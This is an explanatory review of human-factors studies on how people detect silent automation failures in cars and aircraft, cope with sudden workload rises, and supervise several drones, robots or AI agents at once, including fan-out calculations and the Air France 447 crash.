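
A silent failure is one that occurs without any explicit alert to the supervisor. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with a planned takeover, in which the automation detects that it is reaching a limit and issues a takeover request, asking the driver to resume control. A silent failure also differs from a missed alarm. Making an alarm more noticeable might help a supervisor who would otherwise miss it, but a silent failure triggers no alarm.

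Whether a failure comes with a warning depends partly on where the supervisor is looking. Mole and colleagues point out that a warning that is only an icon is in effect no warning for a driver who is looking elsewhere. In this sense, the loss of altitude hold on Flight 401 came almost without warning.

Silent failures differ in what the automation goes on doing. It may switch off, as altitude hold did. It may keep working but do the job badly, for example by steering slightly too little. Or it may work normally from a wrong picture of its surroundings and steer smoothly towards a pedestrian it has not detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, concentrate on this last kind of failure. It need not be silent, because a separate sensor might detect the pedestrian and sound an alarm. But the system that missed her cannot raise that alarm itself, because nothing in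 its own data indicates an error.

Without an alert, the supervisor can detect a failure only through its effects, by comparing what the automation does with what it should be doing. The effects often start small. A car that has begun to drift looks much like one that is wandering a little within its lane, and once the difference is obvious, the driver has less time to correct the drift. Some failures have no effects for a while. If adaptive cruise control has stopped detecting other vehicles, it will still hold its speed on an empty road. When a car in front slows down, the driver has to notice that her own car is not braking, which requires knowing when it normally would.

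### Steering failures on a bend

Mole and colleagues measured how quickly drivers find a steering fault. They recruited 20 students and staff at a British university, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant supervised a simulated car in 192 trials of 15 seconds. The car drove itself at 18 mph along a short straight and into a tight bend. Between five and nine seconds into each trial, the automation began to steer slightly too much or too little, and the car drifted towards the edge of the road. Participants had to keep the car on the road by pulling a paddle behind the wheel to take control and then steering.

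The researchers graded the failures by time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave its lane if the driver did nothing. In the most severe failure, the car stopped turning and went straight on, which left the driver 2.2 seconds. The mildest failure left nearly 20 seconds, longer than the trial.

For a car that goes straight on at a bend, a simple formula gives the approximate time to lane crossing:

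t = √(2Rd) / v

Here R is the radius of the bend, d is the distance to the edge of the lane and v is the speed. On a rural bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car in the middle of a 3.65-metre lane at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second) has 1.6 seconds before it crosses the line. This calculation treats the car as a single point, as Mole and colleagues did. The side of a car 1.8 metres wide would cross the line after about 1.1 seconds.

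When a failure was milder, participants took control with more time to spare, but they also responded later. For each extra second available at the moment of failure, the time left at takeover rose by 0.36 seconds. Since the time left is the time available minus the response time, the other 0.64 seconds went into a later response. With the study's estimates for the average driver, this gives:

time left = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available

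response time = time available − time left = 0.64 × time available − 0.33

| Time available at failure | Average response time | Average time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s |
| 4 s | 2.23 s | 1.77 s |
| 8 s | 4.79 s | 3.21 s |

Drivers may have responded later partly by choice. A driver who notices a slow drift has time to wait and see whether the automation corrects it, and the measure does not separate noticing the drift from deciding to respond.

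In half the trials, participants also listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button whenever they heard one of two targets, and reported at the end how many of each they had heard. This memory task reduced the time left at takeover by 0.10 seconds on average (95% interval 0.01 to 0.19). The reduction was about the same for severe and mild failures. The task also made participants turn the wheel about 12% less in equally urgent situations.

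The average delay was only a tenth of a second, and participants left the road in only nine of more than 3,600 trials. But drivers leave the lane because of unusually slow responses, which an average doesn't show. To estimate how often this would happen, Mole and colleagues simulated many drivers with their statistical model and counted a takeover as too late if less than half a second remained. With two seconds available at failure, the simulated drivers left the lane 1.3% of the time without the memory task and 4.4% with it. Most of the variation in the model came from differences between the same person's responses (61%) rather than differences between people (35%). Choosing only the quickest drivers as supervisors would therefore remove only part of the risk.

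Mole and colleagues regard these rates as a best case, because their participants met a failure in every trial and had little else to look at. They estimate that if drivers responded one second later, the car would leave the lane in more than 75% of failures, both on the rural bend and on a motorway bend where drivers have 2.7 seconds before leaving the lane. The formula for response time gives an average of about 0.7 seconds on the rural bend and 1.4 seconds on the motorway. The estimate is so high because, with a second added, the average driver would respond when already out of the lane on the rural bend and 0.3 seconds from its edge on the motorway.

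The extra second is the weakest part of this estimate. It comes from research on takeover requests, in which drivers were about a second slower the first time. Surprise might delay drivers less when the car visibly fails to follow a bend than when a request appears on an ordinary stretch of road. The simulator also had no motion or vehicle sounds, either of which might alert a real driver sooner.

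### Failures while drivers look at something else

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns*, studied failures in which the automation switched off. Thirty drivers travelled at 70 mph on a simulated motorway with their hands off the wheel. The car returned to manual control six times on each of two drives, and each time the steering shifted by 0.2 degrees, a change chosen to be hard to notice. A dashboard icon showed that the automation was off, but there was no sound.

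On both drives, the drivers read words aloud from roadside signs, which gave them a reason to watch the road. On one drive, they also had to find and touch the upward-pointing arrow in a grid of 16 on a screen in the centre of the car. In the ten seconds before a failure, 34% of their fixations were on the road ahead with this visual task, compared with 75% without it.

The drivers eventually took over after all 360 failures, in 2.18 seconds on average with the arrow task and 1.49 seconds without it. (The published text appears to swap these two means, since it says that the task slowed drivers down.) The centre of the car strayed into another lane after 35 failures with the task and 15 without it.

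Drivers responded faster on curves (1.52 seconds) than on straights (2.41 seconds), probably because a car that stops following a curve soon goes visibly off course. But 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened on curves, where drivers had more to correct. Faster responses were therefore not necessarily safer, which supports measuring the time left at takeover as well as the response time.

The perfect detection rate is weak evidence of how well drivers detect failures they do not expect, because these drivers knew from their instructions that the automation would fail at certain points "with no other warning", and a failure came every one to three minutes. They still became faster with practice, from 2.21 seconds at the first failure to 1.57 at the third. Pilots in the pooled simulator studies, by contrast, missed half of the outside events that took them completely by surprise.

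In the arrow task experiment, the experimenters told drivers that they did not need to look out for failures, because their main goal was to beat their score. Some of the delay may therefore come from drivers following the experimenters' priorities.

### Braking when cruise control fails

In another experiment, *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019), 49 drivers received no details of the failures beforehand. They followed a van on a simulated highway at 100 km/h. On the first drive they used ordinary cruise control, which held the speed but left all braking to them. On the second they used adaptive cruise control, which also kept a gap of 2.5 seconds by braking when the van did. The van braked six times on each drive. The third and sixth times it braked on the second drive, the adaptive system did not respond and the car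 continued at 100 km/h.

Drivers braked significantly later after these failures than when using ordinary cruise control. They braked sooner when the van slowed harder, and sooner at the second failure than at the first. The experiment may understate the delay, because the drivers had already spent a whole drive braking for the same van.

Afterwards, 27 drivers said they had recognised the failure because the system did not behave as they expected, and 12 because the gap shrank too much. Nine had not noticed any failure, but they apparently braked anyway, since the analysis of braking times covers all 49 drivers. A driver can evidently respond to a hazard without realising that the automation has failed, and would then have no reason to trust it less.

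Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues explain the delay with evidence accumulation, the idea that a person acts once enough evidence has built up. The evidence here is looming, the way a vehicle appears to expand as it gets closer. Dividing the rate of expansion by the vehicle's apparent size gives one divided by the time to collision, so a van ten seconds from collision has a looming value of 0.1 per second. The accumulated evidence A changes as follows:

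dA/dt = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + noise

The driver brakes when A reaches 1. The gain k is the weight given to unexpected looming, and m is all other evidence for or against braking.

This equation allows two explanations of late braking. Drivers who use adaptive cruise control may expect some looming before the system slows the car, so only looming beyond that amount counts as evidence. Or monitoring the system may make them less alert, which lowers k.

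Suppose the looming is steady at 0.1, and m and the noise are zero. With k at 4.8, the value fitted to ordinary cruise control, a driver brakes after 1/(4.8 × 0.1), or 2.1 seconds, if she expects no looming, and after 4.2 seconds if she expects half of it. If she expects none but is less alert, so that k falls to 1.6, the value fitted to the failures, she brakes after 6.3 seconds. The differences in the experiment were smaller because looming increases as the gap closes.

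The lower-alertness model fitted the data somewhat better, mainly because it reproduced more of the variation in braking times, but it needed a new value of k taken from the failure data. The expectation model kept the settings that fitted ordinary cruise control and still predicted the average braking times after a failure, which is a harder test. Drivers' comments afterwards also support the expectation model. Nobody measured alertness, and it had little time to decline because the drivers had not used the adaptive system for long when it first failed. Both explanations could still be partly right.

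Neither model transferred well between experiments. With settings taken from earlier studies of emergency braking, both predicted responses 0.7 to 0.9 seconds later than the real ones. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues suggest that drivers in the earlier studies were more surprised.

Evidence accumulation could also explain why drivers responded later to mild steering faults but with more time to spare. A small error that lasts can add up to as much evidence as a large, brief one. Drivers kept 0.36 seconds of each extra second available to them. They would have kept none of it if they had waited for a fixed level of danger, and all of it if their response time had been fixed. *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021), a project on automated cars that travel in close convoys, also found that visual information was important in predicting how drivers brake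 and steer.

### Visual and auditory tasks compared

If drivers gather this evidence mainly by eye, a task that takes their eyes off the road should delay them more than one they do by ear. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, who took 2.72 seconds on average to take over. Some of the studies had compared two conditions directly:

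| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Handheld device, compared with none | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

Auditory tasks had no significant effect in a statistical model that allowed for the other factors, whereas visual tasks and handheld devices did. This seems to conflict with the delay that Mole and colleagues found, but a delay of 0.1 seconds is easy to miss in a collection of such different studies. The letter task also required participants to press buttons and keep count, not just listen.

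The average and spread of takeover times were strongly correlated across studies (r = 0.82). Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to make the slowest responses much slower, and the slowest responses are the most likely to end in a crash.

Only 34 of the 520 average times in the analysis came from conditions without a takeover request. An audible request can make a driver look up from her phone, but in a silent failure she may not look up until she finishes what she is reading. Visual tasks might therefore do more harm in silent failures than the table suggests. Consistent with this, the delay in the experiment by Louw and colleagues was about 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for hands-free visual tasks. However, this is only one experiment, and its arrow task also involved touching the screen, which may explain some of the difference.

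### Drivers who see the hazard but do not act

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not solve the whole problem. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports two test-track experiments in a car that appeared to drive itself. In the first, drivers supervised the car while it followed another vehicle, which swerved to avoid an object in the lane. The automation neither avoided the object nor gave a warning. One third of the drivers responded late or not at all and crashed. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed as often as those who did not.

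Louw and colleagues describe a similar test-track study in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag even though they were looking at it. Inattentional blindness could explain this, but Pipkorn suggests that some drivers may instead not have understood that they needed to act. A supervisor has to notice both the hazard and that the automation is not dealing with it. A camera that checks where she is looking can help her notice the hazard, but not that the automation is failing to respond.

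In the second experiment, drivers did not have to supervise the car, and it issued a takeover request shortly before the hazard came into view. All of them took over and none collided. The request may not explain the whole difference in results between the two experiments, because the driver's role also differed. A car can make such a request only if it detects in time a situation it cannot handle.

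### Displays of what the car has detected and plans to do

A driver might realise sooner that the car will not act if she could see what it has detected and its planned path. Wang and colleagues tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator that drew graphics over the view of the road. One group saw a coloured box round each object the car had detected. Another saw the car's planned path as a green line, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Half of each group drove in daylight and half at night.

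Each driver faced six silent failures, in which the car did not respond correctly to a hazard such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. In each failure, the box was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both. After each event, drivers rated their awareness of the situation and their trust in the system.

The boxes raised reported awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on ratings that averaged 5.2 and went up to 7. Drivers who saw both displays reported less awareness than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the view was cluttered. The green line raised trust by about 16 points, and the two displays together by about 21, on ratings that averaged 46.

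Better awareness did not clearly lead to better takeovers. Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed (15%). Daylight and a hazard clearly visible from the start made success more likely, but the type of display had no significant direct effect. Wang and colleagues did find an indirect effect, in which the displays raised awareness and drivers with higher awareness took over successfully more often. But drivers rated their awareness after they knew how the event had ended, and those who had just failed to react may well have rated themselves lower. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could also have missed a moderate direct benefit.

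Drivers who could see the planned path trusted the car more, even though it had just failed. If this extra trust leads them to check the road less often, showing the path could make later failures harder to catch, but the experiment did not test this.

The group with the line did not report more awareness than the group with the boxes, even though a green line running through a pedestrian is visible evidence of a problem and should be easier to notice than a missing box. The line may still help in some situations, since Wang and colleagues mention an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures.

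Both displays reveal only failures of detection or planning. In a steering fault like the one Mole and colleagues simulated, the displays could box every object and show a correct planned path while the car drifted out of its lane.

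## Sudden rises in demand after a quiet period

When a supervisor notices a failure, she suddenly has to diagnose it and take over from the automation while keeping up with her other tasks.

A rough measure of workload is the time tasks need divided by the time available. In a made-up example, a pilot who spends two seconds in every 20 checking the autopilot has a workload of 10%. When the autopilot disconnects, flying by hand might take half her time, working out the cause another half, and talking to the controller a fifth. Her workload is now 120%, so she has to drop or delay something. Diagnosis is the easiest task to put off, because the aircraft goes off course almost at once if she stops flying it. However, until she has diagnosed the problem, she may be flying the aircraft the wrong way.

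### Present load and change of load

Researchers call a change from one level of demand to another a workload transition. The National Research Council's *Workload Transition* (1993) grew out of a US Army plan for tanks with smaller crews. A crew might wait with its tank for up to 72 hours, mostly sleeping and watching displays, and then suddenly have to fight. The council saw the same pattern in control rooms, cockpits and emergency rooms, where a long wait ends with an unexpected event that raises workload, stress and danger together. It found many case studies of teams that failed in this situation, but little research. It also pointed out that most transitions go unnoticed because crews handle them routinely, so the case studies exaggerate how often people fail.

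People do worse when demand is high, so a drop in performance after a failure does not show that the change itself did any harm. To isolate the change, researchers have to compare people who are doing the same work now but were doing different work before. Here is how that might look, again with made-up figures:

| Work before | Work now | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | 10% |
| Hard | Easy | 14% |
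| Hard | Hard | 30% |
| Easy | Hard | 36% |

When a supervisor's work goes from easy to hard, their miss rate is 26 percentage points higher than if the work had stayed easy. Twenty of those points come from the difficulty of the work, and anybody doing it would show that increase. The other six come from the change, and only they would be a reason to keep supervisors busier during quiet periods.

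*MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review, describes an experiment with NASA's task battery in which most of the significant differences were between easy and hard work. But people who had just finished a hard stretch did worse at the easy work than people whose work had been easy throughout. Psychologists call this after-effect hysteresis, and according to *Neural Correlates of Workload Transition in Multitasking* (Kim, House and colleagues, 2019), they observe it most often when demand falls, whereas a supervisor facing a failure has to cope with a rise in demand.

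McKendrick and Harwood (2019), in *Cognitive Workload and Workload Transitions Elicit Curvilinear Hemodynamics During Spatial Working Memory*, cite studies in which people detected fewer signals after the signals abruptly began to come faster. They conclude that changes in either direction generally lower performance, but call the evidence on direction mixed. *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* describes the harm as robust, though it relies on largely the same experiments. A sudden rise therefore plausibly harms performance beyond the effect of the harder work itself, but nobody has shown that this extra harm is large by comparison. Speeding up a task that people are already doing is also a milder change than an automation failure, after which they must switch from monitoring to flying or driving.

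### Load changes before a road hazard or a system failure

In a 2023 dissertation at North Carolina State University, *The Influence of Cognitive Load on Operator Decision-Making When Using Vehicle Automation*, Wagner showed people online videos of about a minute each, seen from the driver's seat of a simulated car that controlled its own steering and speed. They pressed a button when they wanted to take over. Before each video, they saw a grid of arrows for one second and had to remember the route it showed until the video ended. Some people did three videos with an easy version of this memory task and then three with a hard version, while others did the hard ones first.

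In the first experiment, 72 people saw ambiguous hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. In the second, 85 people saw the automation gradually fail. In both experiments, the difficulty of the memory task had no reliable overall effect on whether people took over at the right time or how soon they took over. Its effect depended on whether the load had risen or fallen and on how many videos people had already seen. Wagner concludes that a rapid change of load may be demanding in itself.

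The clearest sign of a transition effect comes from participants in the second experiment whose load rose after the third video. On average, they took control 25.6 seconds before the failure in the third video, 11.3 seconds after it in the fourth, and 25.1 seconds before it in the fifth. A transition effect should cause a delay straight after the change that is gone one video later, as happened here. But somebody who presses the button 25 seconds before a failure is not responding to it. These early averages are also hard to reconcile with the experiment's other measure, on which participants mostly took control at the right time.

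A more basic weakness is that the design had no group whose load stayed the same, so the effect of the change can't be separated from the effects of practice and tiredness. In the second experiment, the hard memory task was also barely harder than the easy one (77% correct against 79%), whereas the first experiment had a clear difference (58% against 84%). The load changed between videos, so nobody's load rose suddenly while they were supervising the car.

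Wagner describes an earlier driving experiment by Merat and colleagues that was closer to the real situation because it included a critical incident. Among drivers who were also playing twenty questions, those who had been using automation slowed down less effectively for the incident than those who had been driving by hand.

### Four accounts of unreadiness

There are several explanations of why a quiet spell might leave a supervisor unready. They are easy to run together, since all of them predict a slow or poor response to a failure. They differ in what else they predict:

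| Account | What goes wrong | Distinct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken capacity | The supervisor has less attention available | She does worse at any demanding task, even one unrelated to the automation |
| Withdrawn effort | She has the attention but is not using it | A reason to try harder restores her performance |
| Lost awareness | She does not know what state the system is in | A good briefing restores her performance, even if she has been idle |
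| Startle | A sudden event disrupts her thinking | The harm depends on how abrupt the event is, and soon fades |

The first account is malleable attentional resources theory. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that attentional capacity shrinks to fit a reduced workload. If a person can normally manage 100 units of work and a quiet hour shrinks her capacity to 60, a failure that demands 80 will overload her, even though she could have managed it comfortably if she had been busy beforehand.

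Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked in a simulator under two levels of automation. Reaction times were much longer than in manual driving. This is weak evidence for the theory over the other accounts, because they also predict late braking and the manual data came from previous work. A better test would measure capacity directly, using a task unrelated to driving.

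How fast capacity recovers also matters. The National Research Council cites an experiment in which people shifted attention between two tasks within a few seconds when one suddenly became harder. If reduced capacity recovered as quickly, the delay would matter a great deal to a driver whose car has stopped steering on a bend, but much less to a pilot with several minutes to respond. The experiment does not show how fast capacity recovers, though, because people can move attention between tasks without any increase in their total capacity.

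During a quiet period, a supervisor's capacity for attention may shrink, or they may just make less effort, and it is hard to tell which has happened. Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues, in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, mention a driving experiment in which people followed automated directions. Those who rated the task as less mentally demanding were more likely to miss something relevant, which either explanation could account for. Both explanations assume that quiet monitoring is undemanding, a traditional view that Grier (2003) disputes. If watching for rare signals is hard work, a supervisor could be tired by the time something fails.

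On the third account, the supervisor is out of the loop and lacks information, though her attention may be fine. *Automotive automation* (Young and Stanton, 1997) describes an argument that this results from a lack of continual feedback and interaction. The students who lost their decision aid in the robotic-arm experiment were in a similar position, since they knew something had failed but not what. Louw (2017) found that starting to avoid the hazard too late predicted whether drivers crashed, but how long they took to resume control did not. This also fits the account, since a driver can evidently resume control promptly without knowing what to do next.

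Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. It tenses the muscles, speeds up the heart and briefly disrupts thinking. It differs from surprise, which is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened, and which can occur without an intense stimulus. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) gives a biological reason why sudden stress could do harm. The prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and flexible thinking, works best with moderate levels of noradrenaline and dopamine. Too much of either suppresses it and activates deeper brain areas that trigger fast, well-learned responses, which suit only simple and familiar situations. Testing this account would require comparing an abrupt failure with the same failure developing gradually, and neither Wagner's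 experiments nor the following one made that comparison.

### An unexpected truck on the runway

Kennedy and colleagues' experiment is relevant to the first two accounts. At NASA's Langley Research Center, 60 non-pilots in three groups of 20 flew or monitored the last five minutes of a simulated landing. The full-automation group only monitored the flight path and speed, the partial-automation group steered while the automation controlled the speed, and the manual group did both.

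A truck drove onto the runway about ten seconds before touchdown. The screens went blank just before the aircraft landed, and a questionnaire asked whether participants had seen anything on or above the runway. They then repeated the landing, and this time a small plane flew across the runway in front of them.

In *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, Kennedy (2021) rescored the first landing, counting the truck as detected by anyone who had described it anywhere on the questionnaire. This changed 18 of the original 42 misses to detections.

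| | Full automation | Partial automation | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the truck, original scoring | 85% | 50% | 75% |
| Missed the truck, lenient scoring | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Missed the plane on the second landing | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Average workload rating, first landing | 25 | 35 | 40 |

The group with the least to do missed the truck most often, so low workload did not help people notice it. The partly automated group did best under both scoring methods, but under the lenient one only its advantage over the fully automated group was statistically significant.

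On the second landing, eight of the 17 people with full automation who had missed the truck noticed the plane, compared with two of the 15 in the manual group. The full-automation group also reported more mental demand and effort than before. Kennedy and colleagues infer that the people who were only monitoring had spare attention and started to use it, whereas those flying by hand had little left to redirect.

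This result fits withdrawn effort best. Shrunken capacity can also explain it, because on that theory capacity grows once people give themselves more to do. Expectancy must also have played a part, since the questionnaire was almost an instruction to watch the runway. But everyone received the same hint, and the manual group hardly benefited. With so few people, the difference between eight out of 17 and two out of 15 is only of borderline statistical significance.

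Kennedy also found that people with wider pupils were more likely to notice the truck. Each extra millimetre cut the odds of missing it by a factor of about four. She suggests that an eye tracker could use pupil width to identify moments when a pilot is likely to miss something. To give a warning, the tracker would need a difference that exists before the event. But she measured the pupils in the eight seconds after the truck began to move, so seeing the truck may have widened them.

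Participants did not have to do anything about the truck, so the experiment shows how ready they were to notice an event after a few quiet minutes, but not how they would have coped with any work that followed.

### States of mind instead of a workload scale

Dehais and colleagues propose replacing the single workload scale, which runs from boredom to overload, with two dimensions. Engagement is the effort a person invests in the goals of the task, and arousal is the body's readiness to respond. Performance is best in a middle zone and can fail in different ways outside it.

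A supervisor with low engagement and low arousal is prone to mind wandering. Low engagement with high arousal produces what Dehais and colleagues call effort withdrawal, in which a person gives up because success seems out of reach. A bored supervisor, by contrast, eases off because nothing is happening. The typical failures at high engagement are perseveration and inattentional blindness or deafness.

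Dehais and colleagues argue against relying on limited capacity alone to explain lapses. If people missed things because their capacity had run out, those with more capacity should miss less, but several studies found no such correlation. Limited capacity also explains perseveration poorly. A crew that insists on landing in bad weather is usually able to break off the approach, and tends to put in more effort as the landing becomes harder. They mention malleable resources theory as an attempt to explain why easy tasks also cause lapses, but consider it too descriptive to turn into measurements.

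The main improvement over a workload score is practical, because two supervisors can do equally badly and need opposite kinds of help, which the score would not reveal. Adding work may help a bored supervisor. In one study that Dehais and colleagues cite, an entertaining extra task kept drivers engaged for longer. Briefly removing information can help a supervisor who is stuck on the wrong goal, as it did with the robot operators. For a supervisor at risk of giving up, Dehais and colleagues suggest a short video of the action required, which sharply reduced reaction times to alerts in complex situations.

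The proposal is weakest at identifying the supervisor's state, which is necessary for choosing the right remedy. Dehais and colleagues recommend watching for reduced activity in part of the prefrontal cortex as a general sign of trouble. But this reduction accompanies mind wandering, effort withdrawal and perseveration, so it could show that a supervisor needs help without showing which kind. They would add heart rate, eye movements and other measures to tell the states apart, and they acknowledge that the framework is still conceptual.

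An experiment by McKendrick and Harwood supports the point that one scale is not enough, but it does not confirm the particular states that Dehais and colleagues describe. They asked 13 students to remember the positions of between one and ten dots. The students' ratings of mental demand rose in a straight line with the number of dots, while the level of oxygenated blood in the left prefrontal cortex followed a curve with two bends. A rating and a brain measurement can therefore respond differently to the same increase in work.

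### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were in charge. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust.

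Within seconds of this failure, the co-pilot at the controls had to fly by hand at high altitude, in an aircraft that now responded differently to his inputs, while the crew faced warnings, messages and unreliable speed readings. He pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, but the crew never identified the stall. Less than three minutes after his return, the aircraft hit the sea and everyone on board died.

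The BEA gave startle a major role, which fits the co-pilot's abrupt, excessive control movements in the first moments. But the crew had more than four minutes to recover, and startle alone is unlikely to explain why they didn't. Loss of awareness better explains the later part. The design of the warning made matters worse. The warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat as valid and started again when the pilots lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set it off.

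The pilots did not mention the stall warning, perhaps because of inattentional deafness. They might equally have heard it and taken it for another false indication, and a cockpit recording cannot show which. There is little sign that they gave up, since they kept trying to control the aircraft. It is impossible to tell whether their capacity had shrunk during the cruise, but they had not been idle, since they had changed course to avoid bad weather two minutes before the autopilot disconnected.

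The BEA also found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. A fully alert crew with the same training might have made the same mistakes. To test this, researchers would have to give comparable crews the same failure in a simulator, after a busy or quiet period, and with or without a warning that something was about to happen.

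## Supervising several systems or AI agents at once

A person supervising several drones, cars or AI agents may have to deal with a failure in one while the others run unwatched. How many she can manage depends on how long she can leave each one alone and how much attention it needs when she returns to it.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out". *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) estimates it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to bring the robot back to its best performance.

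fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots she can handle while she ignores the first, and the 1 added to it counts the first robot.

Suppose each system runs acceptably unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While the supervisor leaves one system alone, she has time to attend to four others, so she can manage five in total. She attends to each in turn over a 75-second cycle, returning to each one just as its 60-second neglect time runs out.

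Now suppose that system A develops a fault and needs 120 seconds instead of 15. The other four run out of neglect time on schedule, counting in seconds from when she turns to A:

| System | Neglect time ends | She turns to it | Time below standard, unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 15 | 120 | 105 |
| C | 30 | 135 | 105 |
| D | 45 | 150 | 105 |
| E | 60 | 165 | 105 |

Staying with a fault in one system is attentional tunnelling only if the fault does not justify neglecting the others, but people often stay when they don't have to. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, describe an experiment by Moray and Rotenberg in which participants monitored four simulated hydraulic systems. When a second system failed 75 seconds after the first, they took much longer to detect it. Kerstholt and colleagues later gave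 people a way to stabilise one faulty system temporarily while they dealt with another. Most participants didn't use it, although some handled the faults very well.

For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time, which is how long it can run acceptably without attention, is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. One system that needs frequent attention can therefore limit how many the person can supervise. If one of the five systems ran acceptably for only 30 seconds unattended, the supervisor could manage only two others alongside it.

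Making systems more autonomous does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time but gets less done, and that a robot needing elaborate instructions may run longer but take up more of a person's time overall. Interaction also takes more effort as the team grows, because the person has to remember what each robot is doing.

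### What the formula leaves out

In the example, a supervisor at the full fan-out of five systems is busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four systems would keep the supervisor busy 80% of the time and three would keep her busy 60%, so three is a more realistic number.

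Cummings and Mitchell also add the time that systems spend waiting. A system may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each system in the example waits five seconds for its turn and another ten seconds for her to notice it, the fan-out falls from five to three.

Cummings and Mitchell estimated these waits with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones that largely flew themselves. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators took time to notice that a drone needed them. Even when the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. More automation shortens the queue, but the operator still has to notice the exceptions. Cummings and Mitchell regard the revised figure as an upper limit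 on how many drones a person could control, not a forecast.

Switching between robots also takes time. According to Crandall and colleagues, a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator works out what it has been doing, so she has to return to it before its neglect time is up. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, separately count the time she spends deciding which robot to attend to next.

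A supervisor can also misjudge how long a system can run alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish between how long a robot can run alone and how long the person thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people managed, and a model that included this difference was more accurate. If the supervisor in the example thinks her systems can run alone for only 30 seconds, she returns too early and can manage only three. If she thinks they can run alone for 120 seconds, she may take on nine, and each will then spend 60 seconds of every 135-second cycle below standard. The second mistake is harder to discover because she is not watching a system when its performance falls below standard.

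### One pilot with two drones

In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, 36 student pilots each flew one simulated mission with a single drone and another with two. (The report's abstract lists 24 pilots, but its methods and statistics show 36.) Each drone had its own screen and joystick. On each of ten legs, the pilots flew to a target and answered questions about it. On the way, they searched the camera picture for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges. When a gauge drifted into its red zone, they had about 30 seconds to notice.

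Twelve pilots steered by hand and got all their information by eye. Another twelve also steered by hand but heard an alarm when a gauge failed, and heard their instructions as speech. The last twelve had an autopilot that steered once they had typed in the destination.

| | Manual and visual | Auditory alerts | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge failures detected, one drone | 85% | 92% | 93% |
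| Gauge failures detected, two drones | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to detect a failure, one drone | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| Time to detect a failure, two drones | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |
| Bunkers detected, one drone | 57% | 45% | 92% |
| Bunkers detected, two drones | 40% | 28% | 79% |

With the alarm, pilots detected nearly every gauge failure, even when flying two drones, and took half the time or less. The alarm did not help them find bunkers, and the lower figures in that column could be due to chance. Pilots who had the autopilot found far more bunkers but were not reliably better at detecting gauge failures.

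The autopilot helped partly by keeping the drones on course, which brought more bunkers into view. But pilots with two drones also found a larger share of the bunkers that appeared on screen, 79% with the autopilot and 52% without it. Relieving them of steering evidently freed some of their attention, which they gave to the camera picture rather than the gauges. Designers who automate one task to improve monitoring can't assume that operators will use the spare attention where it is needed.

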